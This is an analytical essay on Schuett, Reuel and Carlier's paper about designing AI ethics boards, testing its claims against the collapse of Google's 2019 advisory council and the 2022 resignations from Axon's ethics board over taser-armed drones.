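# Lessons from failed AI ethics boards: the study by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

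## What the paper asks and how it answers

An AI ethics board promotes ethical conduct in an AI company, mainly by advising and monitoring the company's directors. Google announced one in 2019 and closed it a week later. Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, also had an ethics board. In June 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned over the company's plan for taser-armed drones.

With these failures in view, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier asked in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) how an AI company could build a board that lowers the risks its systems pose to society. Jonas Schuett and Alexis Carlier were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre in Oxford, and Anka Reuel was at Stanford University. They posted the preprint on 14 April 2023, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version under the same title on 15 February 2024.

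### Where an ethics board would fit

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive and other senior executives manage it from day to day. The directors set the company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its executives. They must by law act in the company's best interest, and they usually delegate some work to committees for audit, risk or pay.

Many directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives run the risky activities, know more about them, and may tell the directors only what they think the directors want to hear. Companies in other industries deal with this through internal audit, an in-house team that reports to the directors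 instead of management and checks how well the company manages risk. An ethics board would give the directors another source of advice and an additional check.

The preprint defines an ethics board loosely as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The journal version keeps this as a first approximation but adds a defining function: an ethics board advises the company's directors and their committees, and keeps watch over them, in matters of ethical standards and in ethical issues that bear on the directors' own responsibilities. This is clearer, but it fits the paper's examples badly. Meta's Oversight Board, the main working model, rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal committee, recommends whether a model should go ahead. Neither body, as the paper describes them, mainly advises directors.

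### Two questions and five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask what key design choices an AI company has to make when it sets up an ethics board, and how those choices could affect the board's ability to reduce societal risks from AI.

They restrict both questions to companies that build the most advanced AI, including research labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and large technology companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Google. They define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They care most about threats to the lives and physical safety of large numbers of people, including unlikely but enormous ones, and consider harm caused by accidents and by misuse. They are much less concerned with a company's own financial losses, lawsuits and bad press.

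Neither failure is a good test by that standard, because Axon is not a leading AI developer and Google's council lasted a week. We can learn something from the two cases about how an ethics board fails, but not how much harm a board would have prevented had it survived.

The authors break the first question into five choices, each with many options. The table gives one option for each.

| Design choice | What the company must settle | One option |
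|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | What the ethics board is for | It oversees the release of new AI models |
| Legal structure | Whether it stands inside or outside the company | It is a separate legal entity with a contract |
| Membership | Who sits on it, and for how long | A special formation committee picks the first members |
| Decision-making | How it votes, and whether the company must comply | A majority of the members present decides |
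| Resources | Where its money and information come from | The company funds a trust several years ahead |

These choices constrain one another. An internal board, made up of employees, can easily learn what is happening in the company, but senior management can dissolve it. An external board is more independent but has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share. A company that wants its ethics board to review its risk management will probably get little from members who work only an hour or two a week.

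For every choice, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list the options, illustrate them with real boards and reason about the likely effects. On size, for example, they count 22 members at Meta's Oversight Board, 20 on the committee that advises Microsoft's leadership on AI, 8 on Google's council, 11 on Axon's ethics board, and 11 American and 7 British members on the council that Axon announced afterwards. They reason that larger boards can take on more cases and include a wider range of people, while smaller boards agree more easily but are more affected by one member's conflict of interest. Their rule of thumb is that a board with more cases should have more members. They do not ask whether large boards have done better than small ones. The two boards that failed were much smaller than Meta's and Microsoft's, but these are too few boards to support any conclusion.

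Schuett, Reuel and Carlier answer the second research question by argument only. They don't measure any change in risk or compare outcomes between companies with and without an ethics board. Some of their arguments are still good. For example, they point out that an ethics board that helps with risk assessments could do harm, because other teams might rely on it and check less carefully themselves. This would be worst where the board has time only for a quick look.

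### What changed between the preprint and the journal version

The preprint lists six responsibilities that an ethics board could have:

- advising the board of directors
- overseeing model releases and publications
- supporting risk assessments
- reviewing the company's risk management
- interpreting its ethics principles
- serving as a contact for whistleblowers

The journal version lists five responsibilities as ones that existing boards already have: advising leadership, overseeing development and deployment, interpreting ethics principles, taking measures against extreme risks, and selecting members of the company's board of directors. An appendix has further suggestions.

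The last item on the newer list was only an idea for further research in the preprint. By the time of the journal version, Anthropic had created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier added it to their discussion of responsibilities, structure and power. The journal version also newly cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, in which directors dismissed the chief executive and then had to resign, as evidence that the choice of directors is vital.

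The preprint of *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* asked whether a board's decisions should be "binding". It said a contract could make them so, even if the company risked only contractual liability for a breach, and named Meta's Oversight Board as the only ethics board with this power. The journal version replaces "binding" with the stricter "enforceable", which means that the company is legally obliged to follow a decision and the board can take legal action to make it comply. Contracts usually fail this test because a company that breaks one typically just pays compensation, while rights that come from company law, such as those attached to a special class of shares, usually pass. Meta's arrangement therefore looks weaker in the journal version than in the preprint, and Anthropic's looks stronger than Meta's. GovAI's own page for the paper still carries the older abstract with "binding"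 in it.

### The four closing claims

Schuett and colleagues end with four claims. First, no single design for an ethics board fits all companies. Second, an ethics board has no function of its own in corporate governance. Most boards support, complement or duplicate the work of other bodies, which is inefficient but worthwhile as a safety net when the stakes are high. Third, most of a board's value depends on its members, and the wrong appointments can threaten its survival. Fourth, apparent formalities, such as the quorum (the smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to count), can make a real difference to how well a board works.

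All four are best read as claims to test. The one about design is hard to refute, and the authors do not keep to it strictly, since they give some fairly general advice. They think a formation committee will often be advisable, they prefer indirect funding to money straight from the company, and they would allow a member to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority. On procedure, they argue that too high a quorum could bias a board toward inaction, and that a board that can meet only at the company's request could not respond properly to an emergency. Both arguments seem plausible, but the authors name no ethics board where either problem has occurred.

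The claim about duplication depends on what oversight a company already has. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier concede that an ethics board that reviews risk management would add little where there is an internal audit team, but say it could add significantly where there is none. Schuett found from public information that the leading AI developers did not seem to have internal audit, a risk committee of the board of directors or a chief risk officer. More recently, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits only three of twelve companies with risk oversight at the level of the board of directors, and one of the three, Anthropic, has no designated risk committee. Nine of the twelve score 10% or less on this measure. Anthropic is also the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board of directors. These scores are based on the companies' written safety frameworks,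 so some companies may have arrangements that they haven't described there. Still, at most of these companies an ethics board looks more likely to fill a gap than to duplicate existing work.

Where the functions do overlap, the overlap can be useful, especially if management cannot pressure both bodies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats Anthropic's trust as a separate body that can provide oversight similar to the directors' own, which supports the preprint's claim. In another overlap, the preprint makes the ethics board the trusted contact for whistleblowers, and Schuett later gave internal audit the same role. He warned, however, that senior management can capture an internal audit team by informal means, so he counts ethics boards among the outside checks a company should also have.

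### Earlier and later work

Schuett and colleagues single out *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler and Basl, 2019), a white paper from the consulting firm Accenture and Northeastern University's Ethics Institute, as the most important earlier work for their purposes, but complain that its discussion "lacks both breadth and depth". The charge about breadth is unfair. Sandler and Basl set out twenty questions in five groups: why the committee exists, which values guide it, who sits on it, what powers it has and how it works. They discuss the quorum, the share of votes a decision needs, whether some members may hold a veto and whether dissenters may publish their own report. They also discuss how to audit the committee itself, for instance by giving it test cases, whereas Schuett and colleagues leave the oversight of ethics boards as an open question.

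Schuett, Reuel and Carlier have a better case on depth. Sandler and Basl mostly leave the answers to each organisation and do not focus on leading AI companies or large-scale harm. They said openly that they were cautious because no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of working well, and they drew instead on committees in medicine and research. One of their precedents is close to the position of AI companies, because American committees on embryonic stem cell research arose from National Academies guidelines, although no federal law required them.

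In early 2024, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort responded directly to the lack of evidence with *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They cite the GovAI paper among several theoretical proposals and note that none was based on observing a board in practice. They interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight had a review board for algorithms at their organisation. The boards differed in almost everything, including how they made decisions. One decided by majority vote, one by unanimity, two by consensus and one through its co-chairs. The other three, including the only one in the technology sector, had no decision-making power. This variety fits the claim that there is no single design, although it may also mean that nobody yet knows which designs work. Nearly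 all of the interviewees found it hard to define success, and none could give a clear threshold for it.

Ten of the 17 interviewees named integration with existing bodies or methods as important for success, more than named anything else. They saw a review board's closeness to existing risk management as a strength, whereas Schuett and colleagues treat overlap mainly as a drawback. Schuett and colleagues also expect internal boards to have little power, since nobody can enforce their decisions in law. Yet five of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe could decide whether a project went ahead, because their organisations had given them that authority. An organisation can take such authority back, and 13 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit. But delegated authority is real power while it lasts, and a test of legal enforceability does not account for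 it. The sample is small and deliberately chosen, and most of the boards come from health and finance, where staff are used to regulation, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to a leading AI lab.

The design questions also arise for bodies that oversee more than one company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would judge AI developers' public answers about who controls their systems. The body could not stop a project; it could only make it visible that a company was going ahead without a good answer. The proposed test of its independence is "Who can remove a member, and who pays them", two of the questions that Schuett and colleagues put to companies in 2023.

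## Choosing the members: Google's council of 2019

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that appointing the wrong members can threaten a board's survival. They base this warning mainly on one case, Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before its members had met.

### From announcement to closure

In June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) presented the council as a source of outside views on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of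 the discussions. The company named eight members.

| Member | Position in March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioural economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Applied mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa |
| Joanna Bryson | AI and psychology researcher, University of Bath |
| William J. Burns | Retired diplomat, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
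| De Kai | Language technology researcher, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of information, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone and automation company |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank |

Critics objected to two of the members. James had spoken against legal protections for gay and transgender people, and her think tank took a hard line on immigration. Gibbens's company worked for the defence industry, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* called Gibbens a contentious choice so soon after the Maven protests.

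On 30 March, Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he would not serve. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* quotes his only explanation, that he did not believe the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". Schuett and colleagues write that he resigned in protest against the council's setup, which goes further than anything he said.

On 1 April, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove James. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* that the group pointed to her tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. More than 1,600 staff had signed by the following evening, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash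 against the Heritage Foundation*. The copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 employees as signatories, and more than 300 people outside Google also backed the letter. Vox also reported a petition against Gibbens, in a passage reposted in Currier's *Kelsey Piper, Vox; Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, but the thousands of signatures were on the letter about James.

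On 4 April Google closed the whole council, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". It promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

### Who should appoint the members

A company's directors can appoint the first members of an ethics board, as Axon's did, or set up a formation committee to choose them, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues often prefer a committee because the job takes time and expertise. They would let the board choose its own later members, since a company that keeps filling the seats can gradually change the board's direction. Anyone may suggest a candidate for Meta's Oversight Board, and a committee of its members reviews candidates' qualifications and checks their backgrounds.

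Google did not explain who had picked the council's eight members or how. Bryson (2019) later wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google had told her it wanted people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things it did not know in-house. They also had to be forceful critics who would speak their minds whatever the consequences, yet willing to listen and change their views. She thought Google had got exactly the council it wanted.

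If she is right, a formation committee might not have helped much. A committee with the same instructions could easily have chosen James, because people who say what they think regardless of the consequences tend to have said controversial things already. It would have made a difference if it had asked employees, or the groups most exposed to harm from AI, about the candidates before Google announced them. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking the company to include employees and marginalised people in its discussions of AI.

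Google also recruited people without telling them who else would be on the council. Floridi had not known, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019), and Bryson learned the other names by email only after she had agreed to join. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity organisation Project Include, called this "a huge mistake" in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Sharing the list earlier would have been easy and might have brought objections out in private, but it probably wouldn't have been enough. Floridi and Bryson both stayed on the council, even though Floridi supported the campaign against James, and the pressure that mattered came from employees, who were not candidates.

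### What else the paper advises on membership

**Terms and removal.** Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice. Google's members were to serve only for 2019, but term length had no bearing on what happened. The rules for removal matter more. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only for reasons such as a breach of the board's charter or code of conduct, and never because of a member's substantive decisions. Under that rule Google would have had trouble removing James, since the petitioners objected to views she had expressed before she joined. Because rules that protect independent members from the company also protect badly chosen ones, a company that adopts them has to vet candidates before announcing them.

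The boards discussed in the journal version of the paper have between 5 and 22 members, so Google's council was fairly small. A larger council would have diluted James's influence, but the petitioners objected to her having a seat at all.

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. The biographies Google (2019) published show plenty of technical knowledge and, in Floridi and Bryson, long experience of AI ethics, but nobody with legal training. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, complained that the council had only one philosopher and compared it to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Bryson answered this kind of criticism by saying that the council was never an ethics board and that its members were supposed to know different things. The lack of legal training and the shortage of philosophers had little to do with the protest. James's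 lack of any background in AI contributed more, because it made her appointment look like a political gesture.

The council was reasonably diverse by the measures the paper names (gender, race and geography). Three of the eight members were women, and the members worked in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Hong Kong. James, a black woman who at twelve had helped integrate an all-white school in Virginia, added to the council's diversity by these measures. But Schuett and colleagues also want boards to represent historically marginalised communities. The petitioners wanted the same, and they counted transgender people and immigrants among those communities, so tallying the members by gender, race and geography would not have revealed the problem.

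Senior members get more attention from executives, which is most useful when a board can only advise. Google's council had many senior members. Burns had been the second-ranking official in the State Department, and James had worked in several administrations. The drawback is that senior public figures have long public records.

**Public reputation** is the only item on the paper's list that applies directly to James. Schuett and colleagues warn that highly controversial members, such as people who sympathise with extreme political views, might put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility. James's appointment clearly damaged the credibility of Google's council, but it is unclear whether it put off other candidates, since Acquisti never mentioned her.

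The paper's options for members' working time range from full-time to an hour or two a week, or less if needed. Bryson expected the first meeting to last a full day, which she described as at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from her. Google therefore wanted at most four days, or less than an hour a week over the rest of the year. That small a commitment would have limited what the council could do, but it did not provoke the petition.

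Of all these choices, only the selection process and the attention to reputation could plausibly have prevented the crisis.

### Whether the appointments sank the council

The timing supports the paper's diagnosis. Employees organised against one member, James, and Google cancelled the council three days after they published their letter. Without her, the council would probably have held its first meeting. Acquisti's departure alone is unlikely to have stopped it, and the objections to Gibbens had not led to a comparable protest.

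Still, the petitioners had asked Google to remove only James, and it removed all eight members. It could have dropped her and kept the rest, or kept her and defended the choice. Either would have hurt the company. Conservatives already accused it of bias, and President Trump had just tweeted that he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had discussed "political fairness". But the 2,476 signatures came from at most about one in forty of the more than 100,000 people who worked for Google and its parent company. Bryson had expected Google either to stand by its decision or to correct it, and was surprised that it could do neither.

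Google also announced the council at a time when employees' trust in management had fallen. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that employees learned of Maven and of a censored search engine for China only after the work was under way. Nearly 5,000 employees had signed the letter against Maven, and 20,000 had walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In an internal survey, 74% said they had confidence in Pichai and the management team, down 18 percentage points in a year. Employees who trusted the company more might have given it time to explain an unpopular choice. The appointment of James appears to have triggered the dispute, which ended the council because Google could neither defend the appointment nor reverse it.

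Many critics thought the membership was a distraction, because a council with so little time and no power would have been weak whoever sat on it. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told MIT Technology Review that such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change so quickly. In O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, the researcher Ben Wagner called the council an example of ethics washing, a show of ethics meant to impress the public or lawmakers. Vox, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), proposed a more modest change in which the board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and Google would report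 whether it had followed them and why.

These are good reasons to doubt that the council would have achieved much, but they do not explain why it closed in nine days. A weak board can last for years if nobody objects to its members. More power might even have made the revolt worse, since employees were worried about how much influence James would have over Google's technology. The council's weakness may still have contributed by making it easy to abandon, because Google had handed over no authority and committed no money that it would have had to recover.

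Bryson's account is the best evidence that the council would have done real work. Google planned to spend the whole first meeting on a "stress test" of a draft policy on face recognition, and the staff she spoke to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet. She argued that everyone, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council, would be less safe without that meeting. This claim is hard to assess, because Bryson was a member with a stake in the council's reputation and Google could have ignored the council's advice. But a full day of expert criticism of a draft policy is useful even when the experts can't veto it.

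### Controversial members and political breadth

In calling for James's exclusion, the petitioners argued that AI's harms fall unevenly and follow existing patterns of discrimination, so a body meant to prevent those harms should give a central place to the people most at risk. They also argued that a seat on the council was an endorsement, and that by giving James one, Google was telling transgender colleagues that it considered hostility to their rights a legitimate input. Gregory argued more generally, from human rights law, that nobody with a record of discrimination should sit on such a body.

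James argued the opposite a week after the closure, in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She wrote that Google has enormous control over the information Americans use and should therefore hear a wide range of views, including those of conservatives who suspect it of suppressing them. She said she had wanted to test her own thinking against members who disagreed with her. Some Google employees also defended the appointment, either as a way to broaden debate or as shrewd politics. According to PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019), Bryson, who calls herself a liberal, said Google had told her it needed diversity to convince society broadly, including Republicans. Bryson would have tried to change James's mind in the meetings.

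Political breadth is a good reason to appoint a conservative, but a weaker reason to appoint James, who had no background in AI and had campaigned on the rights of people the council was supposed to protect. A conservative with expertise in privacy or surveillance could have brought much of the same breadth while causing less offence. The paper's test does not settle whether James was a suitable choice, because she led one of the best-known conservative organisations in the United States and the two sides disagreed about whether her views were extreme. If "controversial" means only that enough people will sign a petition, the rule lets the best-organised group veto a candidate. A company would do better to decide beforehand which views or conduct rule a candidate out, publish the criteria and stand by them.

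### Outside advice after 2019

Google did not say in its closing note what would replace the council. The journal version of the paper mentions two Google bodies, both internal. One is Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. The other is its AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Committees like these can give employees a say before a release, but they do not supply the outside opinions that Google promised. Google may have consulted outside experts less publicly, though, since that does not require a standing body.

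## Duties and consultation: Axon's board, 2018 to 2022

Google closed its council before the members had done any work. Axon's ethics board advised the company for four years, saw its unreleased plans and changed some of its products before breaking up. Axon's board is therefore a better case for studying what an ethics board should do and how a company should consult it.

### What a board could be responsible for

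Schuett and colleagues pair most of the responsibilities on their list with conditions under which they would reduce risk.

| Responsibility | What the board could do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advising leaders | Argue against risky research priorities, partnerships or investors | A direct line to the company's directors, who must be able and willing to act |
| Overseeing development and release | Write a release strategy, or review single models and publications | Expertise, resources and, ideally, binding decisions |
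| Interpreting principles | Define vague terms, or judge whether a project breaks a principle | Public principles that already matter inside the company |
| Receiving whistleblowers | Take a case to the directors and advise the employee on legal help or going to the press | Employees' trust, and a member with experience of such cases |

They give no such conditions for measures against extreme risks.

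Axon's board advised leaders, reviewed products in development and listened to employees with concerns. It had no power to stop anything.

### How Axon consulted its board

Axon set up the board in 2018. In their *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the members explained that their job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined. In April 2018, about forty such groups published an open letter. The groups argued that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable, and they wanted people from heavily policed communities at the centre of the board's work. The eleven members reprinted the letter in their report and conceded that they were not as diverse as they should be.

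At their first meeting, the members drew up operating principles, which they framed as promises from Axon to the board. Axon would discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks while still considering it, and any ethically risky product before launch. It would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them.

The members wanted to hear about a product before Axon began designing it, when changes would be cheap and the board might still talk the company out of the idea. Schuett and colleagues put more weight on the release decision. For police equipment, the members' view seems right, because a company that has already paid for development has a strong reason to sell the product.

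At first Axon kept its promises so thoroughly that its presentations took up much of each meeting and left little time for debate. The members complained after two meetings. Axon then began sending briefings and short videos in advance and scheduling meetings so that the board could give advice before a product was too far along.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, and they suggest that a board also build relationships with a few trusted employees. Axon's board had two ombudspeople for this purpose, an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command and a board member, Tracy Ann Kosa. As of June 2019, according to the members, Axon had never failed to supply information they asked for, but they could ask only about what they knew existed.

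In return for early access, the members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but they could not discuss it or warn the public about it before then. If Axon dropped a product, they could never discuss it. The agreements put off some of the civil rights advocates Axon had invited.

**Fees and staff.** Each member could claim $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings, and travel expenses. Some members refused the money or gave it away. Axon also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that works for democratic accountability in policing, to staff the board, and paid it $20,000 towards its costs. Its staff drafted the agendas, led discussions and helped write the reports. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. There is little sign that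 Axon's money compromised the board's independence, since the Policing Project later helped to write a highly critical account of the company's conduct.

### The agreement on face matching

In its first year the board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product. It was mainly concerned with face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. The members examined three uses they expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. All three raised more difficulties than the members had expected. For instance, nobody could say how often police had to take drivers to the station just to identify them, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

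The members concluded that face matching was too unreliable for body cameras and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. They asked Axon to commit to not developing it, but said they would reconsider if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

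The agreement required Axon to give up little, as none of its staff, the company had told the board, were working on face matching for a product. Some later advice concerned products that Axon was already building. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* describes how in 2020 Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence plate reader for police cars. Axon had also built a feature for sending social media posts to the police as evidence. After the board objected, the company disconnected the feature from the platform the public uses to submit evidence. A purely advisory board can evidently change products if it hears about them early and the company is willing to listen.

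### A year's work on the taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a taser, called ION, that police could mount on drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the members set up a subcommittee and studied the plan for over a year. Several of them thought that some uses, such as crowd control and border patrols, should not be considered further. The board settled on the use it found most persuasive, which was confronting an armed person. A taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers in that situation often use a gun instead. With a taser on a drone, they could keep their distance and the person might survive.

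The members first designed the safest pilot they could and only then voted on whether Axon should run it. Their main safeguards were:

- A human would decide on every shot, and the drone would never carry a lethal weapon.
- The taser would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing was lawful and within policy.
- The police agency would need permission from legislators, a condition that one member opposed.
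- Officers would be at the scene and, where safe, able to see both the drone and the suspect.
- The public would get a report and video footage of each use.
- Axon would be able to disable the drones of a customer that misused them.

Some members also wanted to know whether tasers reduce violence, and Axon paid for a social scientist to review the research. Only three studies provided evidence about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, police use of force rose by 10% after officers received tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the tasers at random. Officers in Las Vegas replaced more serious force with tasers, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.

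Schuett and colleagues are lukewarm about boards that commission outside experts, because the company could usually hire the same experts itself. The taser review is a good counterexample. A company that sells tasers has little reason to look for evidence that they increase the use of force, but Axon did so because board members asked.

In May 2022 (Policing Project, 2023), the board voted eight to four against a pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. The four members in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities, and some relied especially on the need for democratic approval.

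The eight members in the majority agreed that the drone could save lives but did not trust the safeguards to work in practice. Police agencies often fail to enforce their own rules, and officers almost never personally pay damages for abuses. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another. Axon could vet the agency that ran a pilot, but it could hardly vet every officer who might use the drone later. The members also disagreed about whether Axon would set a high standard by entering the market first or open the market to less scrupulous rivals.

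The vote depended largely on whether members judged the pilot alone or also the sales that would follow it. There was a good case for the pilot itself, since it was small and would have produced evidence that nobody had. But the majority had reason to fear that the drone would be used more widely than proposed, and Axon soon confirmed that fear.

### The school announcement and the resignations

In late May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might sit in school ceilings until a remote operator, guided by a network of cameras in the building, flew one at the attacker. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the Uvalde shooting was the reason for the announcement.

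Before Axon announced the school drones, its board had studied a narrower plan for a year and rejected it. Members had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use, but Axon never asked them to evaluate it. Axon told them about the announcement shortly beforehand, and they objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Schuett and colleagues leave out much of this history when they write that Axon announced the drones without consulting the board first.

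Even a short review would have raised obvious problems. Attackers often wear body armour, which can make a taser useless, and it was unclear how a drone would reach the right room. Axon later suggested cutting an opening for drones in every door. Board members had also warned Axon for years against constant surveillance, which the school plan required.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but could not accept that the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them. Schuett and colleagues count nine resignations out of eleven members, but the board had eleven members in 2019 and twelve by 2022. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned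 had supported letting police test an armed drone but would not stay after the way Axon announced this one.

After the resignations, Axon said it was "pausing work on this project" to talk to "key constituencies" about the best way forward. The board disbanded soon after.

The former members consider the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult them. The operating principles mostly support this view, because Axon had promised to discuss any risky new technology with the board while the company was still considering it. Axon could reply that the board had discussed taser drones for a year and that the company had announced a plan, not launched a product. The principles did not specify whether a new use of the same device needed a new review, how long a review should take or what would happen if Axon broke its word. A rule against public announcements until the board had reviewed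 the specific use would have closed most of these gaps.

The principles also gave the ethics board no access to Axon's directors. Smith regularly attended its meetings, which helped while he agreed with the members, but they had no formal way to appeal to anyone above him when he overruled them. Of the conditions that Schuett and colleagues set for useful advice, access to the directors is the one the ethics board most clearly lacked.

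### What an ignored board can do

A board that cannot enforce its decisions can still publish its advice, and its members can resign in protest. Schuett and colleagues add that employees and shareholders may support the board. At Axon, most of the pressure came from the board's members. Friedman and colleagues mention no protest by Axon's employees like the one that ended Google's council.

Publication came too late to affect the decision. Axon had agreed to a full public report on the vote, but the members were only starting to write it when the company announced the school drones. Nine members published their reasons with the Policing Project in January 2023. Because of their non-disclosure agreements, they used only product details that Axon had already made public. A board that wants to influence a decision needs the right to publish its advice before the company acts.

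The eight-to-four vote had not stopped Axon, but the company paused the project within days of the resignations. Nine people left together and gave detailed reasons, which put more pressure on Axon than Alessandro Acquisti put on Google when he left its council in 2019 with a brief announcement. But by January 2023 Smith was trying to win teachers, policymakers and the public over to armed drones. In April Axon described robots with "less-lethal" payloads as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the idea but had no product for sale.

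The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes alternatives to violence, also proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but did not share the analysis behind this figure when The Markup asked about it. The company kept the drones in its research plans.

Members who resign also lose early access to new products, and they cannot protest by resigning again. The nine wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled" view of what police suppliers were thinking of building, and had let them inform legislators and the public. But if they had stayed, they would have lent their names to a process that Axon had just openly bypassed. Resigning was probably the better choice for that reason, though the loss became clear when Axon returned to face matching.

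### Axon since 2022

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises it on a limited number of products a year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023, The Markup found no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone too. Axon did not directly answer whether the council was advising it on drones. From the outside, the new council looks considerably weaker than the old board.

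In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face matching on Axon's body cameras. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers took part. It said the watch lists held 6,341 people with safety warnings, such as "armed and dangerous", and 724 with serious criminal warrants. Officers received no alerts on patrol. Colleagues trained in face recognition checked possible matches later, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, and the police were to delete images that matched nobody.

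Smith defended the trial as "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, and that a test outside the United States would show which safeguards it needed. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. This was one of the board's main objections in 2019.

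Smith's defence has some merit, because the old board wanted evidence from real conditions, which a trial can provide. Friedman himself called a pilot "a great idea". But he wanted Axon to publish its evaluations first, and he thought elected legislators should make the decision, not the police and their supplier. EFF, a digital rights group that had signed the 2018 open letter, went further and called for communities to ban all police use of face recognition.

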